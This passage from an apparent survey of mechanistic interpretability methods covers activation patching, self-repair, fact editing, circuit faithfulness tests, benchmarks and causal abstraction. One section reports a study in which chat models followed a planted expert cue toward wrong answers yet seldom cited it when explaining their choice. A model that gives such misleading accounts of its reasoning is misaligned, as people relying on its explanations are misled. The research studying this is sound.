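| Gate | Clean run, corrupt A | Clean run, corrupt both | Corrupted run, restore A | Corrupted run, restore both |
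|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who removes the OR gate's inputs one at a time will miss both, as in the toy network with a duplicate neuron. Restoring the AND gate's inputs one at a time will also lead the researcher to miss both.

Testing every combination would solve the problem, but the number grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the connections that noising finds with those that denoising finds. It labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do, since inputs that add up have an effect in either direction.

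Chen and colleagues checked the AND, OR and ADDER labels on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, although this follows in part from the labelling, because noising had already missed those connections. The labels also depend on the noising and denoising searches returning similar numbers of connections. If noising returns many more, some ADDER connections are labelled AND. Chen and colleagues also found that OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function, whereas AND gates often join different functions that the task requires.

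### Self-repair

GPT-2 small has backup routes of this kind. Wang and colleagues identified three *name mover heads* that copy "Mary" to the output, and found that other heads take over much of the copying when these three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect again. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads increased their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals added together.

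To study this *self-repair* outside a single task, Rushing and Nanda calculated each head's direct effect, which is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They then ablated the head and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect.

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In tests on ordinary text with several families of models, the networks partially compensated for the removal of many heads in later layers. On some tokens the network overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

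Part of the repair came from the normalisation step, which offset roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Another part came from what Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, even though no other component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation.

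Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one, and that it resembles anti-erasure. They asked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose λ in these neurons and measured the contribution E of directions further downstream. If a backup switches on when the main signal fails, its contribution should stay flat until λ falls below some threshold and then rise. If it always responds in proportion to the main signal, its contribution should follow a line,

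E(λ) = a + γλ.

The contributions changed almost linearly with dose. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect prediction. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their contributions rose as the main signal fell. One neuron in Gemma went from lowering the margin for the correct answer by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the experimenters weakened and then reversed the signal. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven had negative slopes.

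This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. It does not establish that the response is exactly linear, because the test doses lay between the fitted ones and another smooth curve could fit them too. The sources of repair also seem to vary between settings. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they audited, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL. Normalisation and a group of heads that normally suppress copying accounted for 0.46 of the resulting 0.97 logits of repair, and the other unablated components supplied 0.51. The same paper found repair in Pythia-410M after crudely rounding the weights of some heads, which damaged those heads without switching them off, so self-repair does not require complete removal.

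Backup heads are hard to find in practice. Gong and colleagues measured the effect of removing each head, both in the intact network and after removing the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed these matched sets instead, the figure was 40 per cent, where chance is 50, so the result depends on which heads are missing.

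They then removed the name movers while holding the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, which prevented those heads from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead. The method was less informative elsewhere. Across 12 tests covering four types of head, its scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

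### Tracing and editing facts

If patching finds where a network stores a fact, changing the weights there should be a good way to change the fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this reasoning in 2022 to develop ROME, which rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one MLP. They chose the layer by *causal tracing*, a form of denoising that corrupts the input by adding random noise to the subject. For a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored clean activations in different layers to find which ones brought the answer back.

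Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at several layers. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

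ROME's average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods, and with tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation, and it explained the most when the editing task used the same noisy inputs as the tracing.

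The two results are compatible because editing a layer can override information that the layer doesn't store. Suppose layer 3 writes "Seattle" into the residual stream and layer 20 reads it. An edit to layer 10 that writes a stronger signal for "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 10 neither wrote nor read "Seattle". Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the network carries information during a run, not where an edit can best change the output. On this reading, a successful edit doesn't confirm a claim about where information is located, nor is such a claim refuted when tracing fails to predict which edits will work.

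In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used methods adapted from chatbot training to find the best possible edit at a given set of locations in a model. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations worked as well as retraining the full model. A successful edit at a proposed location is therefore weak evidence that the behavior is localized there, unless edits elsewhere do worse.

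The location of an edit may still influence its side effects. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) found that editing methods guided by causal tracing often disturbed similar but unrelated facts. Its method, which selects individual neurons, was better at changing the target fact and preserving others, but produced somewhat less fluent text.

### A standard for specificity

Swapping a variable's representation can change an output just because it disturbs the network. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a standard meant to exclude this. To show that a computation uses a variable C, a researcher replaces the representation of C with that of another value, C′. The output has to move in the direction it would take under C′, and by more than it does under a matched intervention that carries no information about C. If Δ measures movement in the predicted direction,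 then

specificity = Δ(intervention on C) − Δ(matched intervention).

Eftekharizadeh applied the standard to the explanations that chatbots give for their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models attributed their answer to the expert in at most 6.4 per cent of cases. The computation that produced the explanation may not have used the cue, or it may have used the cue without the explanation mentioning it.

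One test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the measure of the explanation by 0.194, but activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations, regardless of the cue, so it is weak evidence that the explanation draws on the cue. In a version with inputs of equal length, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, which was within the margin of error.

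In the main test, the experimenter looked for directions representing which option the expert had named. The experimenter fitted these directions to differences between activations on the same question with different cues, then either erased the component along the direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue. One control was a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the activations. The other was a direction fitted by the same procedure with the cue labels shuffled, to test whether the procedure itself yields directions that affect the output.

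Eftekharizadeh fixed the criteria before examining the test questions. The cue direction's effect had to differ reliably from zero, and the control's effect had to be reliably less than half as large. The control's effect also had to lie within ±0.10, where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. This requirement was easy to meet, since no cue direction had an effect larger than 0.003. The table gives the effects as percentages of the effect of changing the cue, along with how well the fitted directions predicted differences between cues on new questions. It includes a fourth model that Eftekharizadeh added later.

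| Model | Prediction (R²) | Effect of erasing (%) | Effect of replacing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | −0.001 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.05 |

The cue was easy to decode in every model, but none of the three main models met the standard. Llama-3.2-3B came closest. Erasing its cue direction had a larger effect than erasing the random direction in all three repetitions, so an experimenter who used only the random control would have reported a success. But erasing the shuffled direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The shuffled control may be too strict, because a shuffled direction is still a weighted sum of real differences between cues and could overlap with the true one. Shuffling also changed which pairs of options the fit compared.

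Llama-3.2-1B met the standard when the experimenter replaced the cue's value, but the edit along the cue direction could have had a larger effect because the edit itself was larger. It was about 3 times as large as the edit along the shuffled direction and 12 times as large as the one along the random direction. Two directions of length 1 can produce edits of very different sizes because erasing or replacing the part of an activation along a direction changes the activation by an amount that depends on both the activation and the direction.

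Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that these tests did not establish use of the cue. The experimenter edited one position in one layer, chosen because the cue was easiest to decode there. In Qwen3-1.7B and both Llama models, this layer was one of the first few, close to where the cue enters the network, and the explanation might rely on a copy of the cue elsewhere. Changing the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion, so even a clear success would not have shown which of the two the model was using.

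## Testing a proposed circuit as a whole

Patching or ablating a single head can show that it contributes to a behaviour. Calling a subset of a network's components and connections a *circuit* makes the larger claim that they can carry out the behaviour without the rest of the network. To test this, experimenters usually keep the circuit intact, ablate everything else and compare the resulting behaviour with the full network's. *Faithfulness* measures how closely the two match.

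### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form a circuit for the indirect object task. They sorted these heads into seven classes. The table illustrates the classes with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a book to".

| Class | Heads | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about each word to the position after it |
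| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry this signal to the last word and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
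| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the heads in C work normally and every other head takes its average value over the sentences with three unrelated names. M stands for the whole model, and the symbol ∖ means "without". Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- *Completeness*: for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.
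- *Minimality*: for every head v in C, there is a subset K of the other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Completeness is a stricter requirement, because removing the same components from the circuit and the model must also affect both similarly. A circuit without the backup heads could be faithful but would be incomplete, since removing the name movers would ruin it while barely affecting GPT-2 small. The set K in the minimality criterion also accounts for redundancy, because a backup head may have no visible effect until the name movers are removed.

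A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Removing randomly chosen subsets affected the circuit and the full model similarly, but a search for counterexamples found subsets whose removal affected the two very differently. They concluded that their account still had gaps.

### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which heads matter, but not the functions in the table's last column. Heads in the circuit run normally whatever label a researcher gives them, so a wrong label leaves F(C) unchanged. In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced *causal scrubbing*, which tests the labels too. If a component computes only one variable, its activation on any other input with the same value of that variable should serve equally well. The test works as follows:

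1. Write the hypothesis as a small diagram of variables and match each variable to a component. One hypothesis might be that the S-inhibition heads pass on which name occurs twice, and nothing else.
2. Choose a test sentence and work backwards from the output.
3. For each component in the hypothesis, choose a random sentence on which its variable has the same value as on the test sentence. Treat that component's own inputs the same way, choosing a new sentence for each.
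4. For each component that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, take the activation from an unrelated sentence.
5. Run the network with these activations, repeat for many test sentences and average the performance.

The verdict is the share of performance that survives,

(scrubbed − random) / (original − random),

where "random" is the performance when the outputs come from unrelated inputs. Take the toy network that outputs a, with data in which a and b are always equal. To test the hypothesis that only h₂ matters, scrubbing takes h₁ from an unrelated input. The output is then right only as often as chance, and the hypothesis scores zero.

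Some false or empty hypotheses still pass. A hypothesis that every component depends on every detail of the input permits no swaps, so it scores 100 per cent without explaining anything. Two hypotheses that group the inputs identically permit the same swaps, so they get the same score. Scrubbing on indirect object sentences therefore cannot distinguish "the name that occurs twice" from "the subject of the last clause", because both describe the same name in these sentences. Errors can also cancel. If a hypothesis wrongly leaves out one head that raises the logit difference by 0.5 and another that lowers it by 0.5, the average logit difference may not change.

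### Statistical tests of six circuits

It is hard to judge whether 87 per cent is good without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned criteria much like Wang and colleagues' into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. They described each circuit by its *edges*, the connections from one component's output to another's input.

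Two of the circuits are in small transformers that the Tracr compiler built from programs, so the correct circuits are known. One program reverses a sequence and the other tracks the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". The other four circuits, including the IOI circuit, come from trained models. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The induction circuit predicts B after a sequence of the form A B … A, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

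The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a given input. In the independence test, the experimenters remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's performance is statistically independent of the full model's. In the minimality test, they compare the effect of removing each edge with that of removing an irrelevant one. They obtain irrelevant edges by adding a random path to the circuit, then deleting part of that path.

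| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI circuit outscored GPT-2 small on 24 per cent of inputs, and the other three circuits from trained models outscored their models on 3 to 10 per cent. It is unclear whether the docstring circuit is minimal. The main results list it as minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges had a significant effect.

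Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that no difference was detected in the data, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real one. That the induction circuit passed the independence test is therefore weak evidence, especially because its dataset has only 40 passages of text.

The circuits did better when compared with random ones, and the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent the size of the full model. Yet Shi and colleagues could delete about a fifth of the IOI circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits therefore contain much of what matters for the task, but also many unnecessary edges.

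Oddly, when the experimenters replaced activations with those from a corrupted sentence, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead.

### How the ablation method changes the score

Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders examined this dependence on the ablation method in 2024. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as heads with particular connections between them, but they obtained the 87 per cent figure by ablating whole heads. This left every connection between the circuit's heads working, including those that were not part of the proposed circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated every connection outside the circuit, average faithfulness rose to nearly 150 per cent. The isolated circuit now favoured "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 small does,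 which made it a worse match by this measure. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with some above 10,000 per cent.

Another example is a circuit in Pythia 2.8B for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays, whose accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues replaced mean ablation with resampling. Mean ablation leaves the model guessing among the three sports, while resampling pushes it towards a different athlete's sport. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods, so the result does not refute the narrower claim that this part of the model recalls the sport.

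Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so no one kind is always right. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must include the parts that work this out. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. On this view, it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of sentences without specifying the ablation. Their strongest example comes from Tracr models. An earlier evaluation had defined the correct circuits by zero ablation but searched for them by resampling, with fairly weak results. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three search algorithms found the correct circuits perfectly.

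Zero, mean and resample ablation can therefore give different scores without any of them being wrong. But testing whole heads is still a mistake when the claim is about connections. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit consists of edges.

### A common benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed the inputs, the ablations and the scores in advance so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. The benchmark covers the indirect object task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For a circuit C in a network N, it defines faithfulness as

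f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network. If k is the proportion of edges in the circuit, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk.

A method has a higher CPR if it finds components that improve performance. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, and 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 150 per cent would therefore improve a method's CPR but worsen its CMD.

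Patching every edge separately is slow, so most methods estimate the effects. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. The estimate is accurate only if the network responds almost linearly. Versions with *integrated gradients* (EAP-IG) average the gradient over several steps between the two inputs or the two sets of activations. The table gives CMD for three settings. The last column shows how well each method ranked the true edges above the others in a model that the benchmark's creators trained to contain a known circuit. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

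| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
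| Similarity of outputs and inputs, no intervention | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues ranked EAP-IG with inputs first overall across all tasks and both scores. The other version of EAP-IG, plain EAP and the learned mask were competitive, while methods that select whole components did poorly. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. This may be because it was run on fewer examples, since it is slow, or because it measures one edge at a time and so can miss redundant edges, as with the OR gate. There is reason for caution about the ranking, because EAP-IG with inputs found the known circuit's edges no better than the method that makes no interventions.

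The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find the part of an activation vector that carries a given variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list of choices. Experimenters replace that part with its counterpart from a run on another input and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains directions to make such swaps succeed, was generally best, followed by selecting ordinary neurons. SAE latents and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were no better than neurons, and swapping the whole vector was generally worst. For the answer's position in science questions given to Gemma-2 2B, average accuracy across layers was 76 per cent for DAS, 63 for neurons, 64 for principal components, 54 for SAE latents and 43 for the whole vector. DAS had an advantage because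 it was the only method that used the proposed algorithm to construct its directions rather than just choose among existing ones.

This track also refined the account of the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads carry both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Mueller and colleagues partly separated the two signals by assigning them to different heads, and separated them better by using directions inside the heads. None of the methods found convincing evidence of a variable that represents carrying the one in two-digit addition. The models may not have such a variable, or it may take a form that these methods cannot detect.

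### Circuits that change with the data

A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a method will return the same circuit when run again on similar data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested this for EAP and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B. It first measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small, one input at a time. An edge's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its average size, while the variation in EAP's estimates often exceeded their average.

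They then drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original examples and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they used the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across models and tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges each would score 0.561 if they shared about 72. Circuits were more stable when the experimenters generated fresh examples (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799).

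Analysis settings mattered even more in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On the greater-than task, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose Jaccard index with the most typical circuit was only 0.086, yet both disagreed with the model on about 20 per cent of inputs, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. The instability on the indirect object task is less informative because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

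Two circuits with different edges may still describe the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying how common the words in a prompt were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. They chose words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control condition. They then extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models using ACDC, an algorithm that deletes an edge whenever removing it barely changes the output.

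In the largest model, the edges that ACDC had found for only one frequency band helped almost as much on the other conditions as on that band. Adding them to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the other conditions. The circuits had appeared to specialise by frequency because those for rare words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands (0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model). Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest.

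Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that the procedure could detect real specialisation by training small transformers on a task where an initial cue determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, circuits for different rules overlapped little, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

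This control makes the negative result on word frequency much more convincing, although small differences may remain. Every model showed a slight advantage for the band on which ACDC had found the edges. The advantage vanished under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near chance, so it could hardly have revealed an advantage in those models. The experiment also did not test for specialisation inside individual components or at particular word positions.

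The study also supports Miller and colleagues' point about edges. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model, when the experimenters kept only the edges common to all conditions, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when they kept every outgoing edge from the same components. The second test is more permissive, so it can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect.

### Certifying a score

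Researchers often watch a score as results come in and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a correction. The experimenter first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. If θ is the true average score and θ̂ the average over n independent tests, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

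|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 2,000 tests and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 0.030, but only if the experimenter fixed the number of tests, n, in advance. To allow for checking after every test, Asiaee replaces δ with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These values add up to δ over all n, so the total chance of error stays within 5 per cent whenever the experimenter stops, but the margin grows to 0.070. A more elaborate method, which accounts for how much the scores vary, reduces it to about 0.005 in the IOI experiments. The guarantee can also cover experimenters who focus their tests on likely failures, provided they reweight the results to match the interventions they originally declared.

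The certificate does not cover whether the score measures the right thing. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted indirect object sentences, restored sets of attention heads, and measured recovery. A 13-head circuit recovered an average of 0.972, and the method certified a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests. The three name movers alone recovered 0.964 and received the same certificate after 110 tests. As in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring late components brings back the answer without explaining the earlier steps. The score also counts any recovery above 1 as exactly 1, which would hide the kind of overshoot that Miller and colleagues found.

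A certificate also applies only to the interventions the experimenter declared. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped some of the remaining units' activations between images in both the original and the reduced network. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99 per cent of the time, and the method certified agreement of at least 95 per cent. Agreement fell to 69 per cent when the chance was raised to 50 per cent.

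## Testing whether a network runs a stated algorithm

Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs for which a variable has the same value. If the hypothesis is correct, the output should barely change. A more demanding test swaps activations between inputs for which the variable has different values, so the hypothesis must predict the new output. To make this prediction, a researcher states the hypothesis as an algorithm, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on its variables and on the corresponding parts of the network have matching effects.

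### The equality task

A common test case comes from psychology. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe its use with young children, chimpanzees and other animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. In symbols,

y = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)),

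so y is true if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes a left comparison L = (x₁ = x₂) and a right comparison R = (x₃ = x₄), then checks whether L equals R.

An *interchange intervention* uses two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives one variable the value it takes on the source. On the base (A, A, B, C), L is true and R is false, so the output is false. On the source (D, E, F, F), L is false and R is true, so the output is also false. Putting the source's value of L into the base run makes both comparisons false, so the output becomes true.

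The researcher then does the same to the network, using activation patching to copy the activations that supposedly hold L from the source run into the base run. If the network now outputs "true", it matches the prediction from the algorithm. Both inputs give "false" on their own, so the network cannot match by repeating the source run's output.

However, a rival hypothesis may predict the same output. Suppose the network keeps a copy of x₁ and computes the answer from all four objects in a single later step. Copying D into the base gives (D, A, B, C), for which the answer is also "true". The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for the base (A, A, B, C) with three different sources. In the last column, the researcher copies the network's whole state, which reproduces the source's answer.

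| Source | Copy left comparison | Copy first object | Copy everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| (D, E, F, F) | True | True | False |
| (D, D, F, F) | False | True | True |
| (A, E, F, F) | True | False | False |

A match is therefore evidence only against rival accounts that predicted a different output. It may also occur by chance, since a network that answered at random would match half the time.

A mismatch shows that the algorithm does not fit the chosen activations, but the researcher may have chosen the wrong activations. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, the first two hidden neurons compare the first pair of objects, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), and h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. Both neurons for a pair are 0 only if its objects match. On the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) the four neurons are (0, 0, 0, 1), and on the source input (0, 1,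 1, 1) they are (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which represents two differing pairs, and the output changes to "true" as predicted. Copying only h₁ changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs, so a researcher who tested only h₁ would get a mismatch even though the network runs the algorithm.

### Scoring the match

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. For a set D of base and source pairs,

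IIA = (number of pairs in D with matching outputs) / (number of pairs in D).

The full definition of causal abstraction asks for more. It requires a translation τ from states of the network to values of the algorithm's variables, and a rule ω that pairs each intervention i on the network with one on the algorithm. For every such intervention,

τ(network's state after i) = algorithm's state after ω(i).

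*Constructive* abstraction also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) expresses this as an *alignment*, which divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for any left over. Each algorithm variable's block has a rule for reading off that variable's value. In the hand-built network, the block for L is {h₁, h₂} and the rule is "true if the two are equal".

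IIA checks only the outputs, and only for the swaps the researcher tried. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. One argument for swaps is that the source input and the algorithm together determine what a swapped-in state is supposed to mean, whereas an arbitrary vector has no agreed meaning.

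### Distributed alignment search

In trained networks, a variable seldom has its own dedicated neurons. The researcher therefore applies an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that rewrites an activation vector in new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and then uses the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) restricts φ to rotations. If h_b and h_s are the activation vectors on the base and the source, the swapped vector is

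h′ = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b),

where the rows of R are k perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula removes the base's values along these directions, puts in the source's values and leaves everything else alone.

Suppose the toy network has h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a − b and output (h₁ + h₂)/2, and the single direction is (1, 1)/√2. The base a = 0, b = 1 gives (1, −1), and the source a = 1, b = 0 gives (1, 1). Replacing the base's component along this direction with the source's gives (2, 0), which is the state for a = 1, b = 1. The swap has changed a and kept b, and the output is now 1. Swapping the neuron h₁ would have changed nothing, since it equals 1 in both runs.

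DAS finds the directions by training R, with the network's weights fixed, to bring the output after each swap as close as possible to the algorithm's prediction. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the researcher chooses k, the number of dimensions to swap, in the original method, while a variant called boundless DAS learns it.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each between 1 and 10, and used DAS to search every layer for a 256-dimensional subspace carrying a given quantity. In the first four layers, swapping X, Y or Z alone had the predicted effects, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only swapping the complete sum had the predicted effects. In between, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has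 access to X, but not Z, when it processes Y. None of the partial sums fitted perfectly, and Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model computes different quantities for different inputs. They proposed assigning different algorithms to different inputs, but the more accurate they required the match to be, the fewer inputs the combined account could cover.

The hypothesis that the subspace holds the complete sum scored 100 per cent in every layer, including those where no addition had taken place. It predicts only that swapping the subspace will produce the source's answer, which also happens if the subspace carries X, Y and Z separately. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence unless the hypothesised algorithm has some internal structure.

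Low scores also need careful interpretation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic, at two stages of a model's post-training. The learned swaps covered about half of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, but they produced the exact predicted answer in only 1 of 64 new problem pairs at one stage and 8 of 64 at the other. Scores were similarly low on the pairs used to choose between training runs, at 3.1 and 9.4 per cent, so the problem was not just that the directions failed to transfer to new problems. Either the model does not represent the carry at that place in that layer, or it represents it in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

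### How an alignment map can do the algorithm's work

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS to current language models and takes high IIA to mean that the causal hypothesis is "faithfully implemented". Whether that follows depends on which alignment maps the researcher allows.

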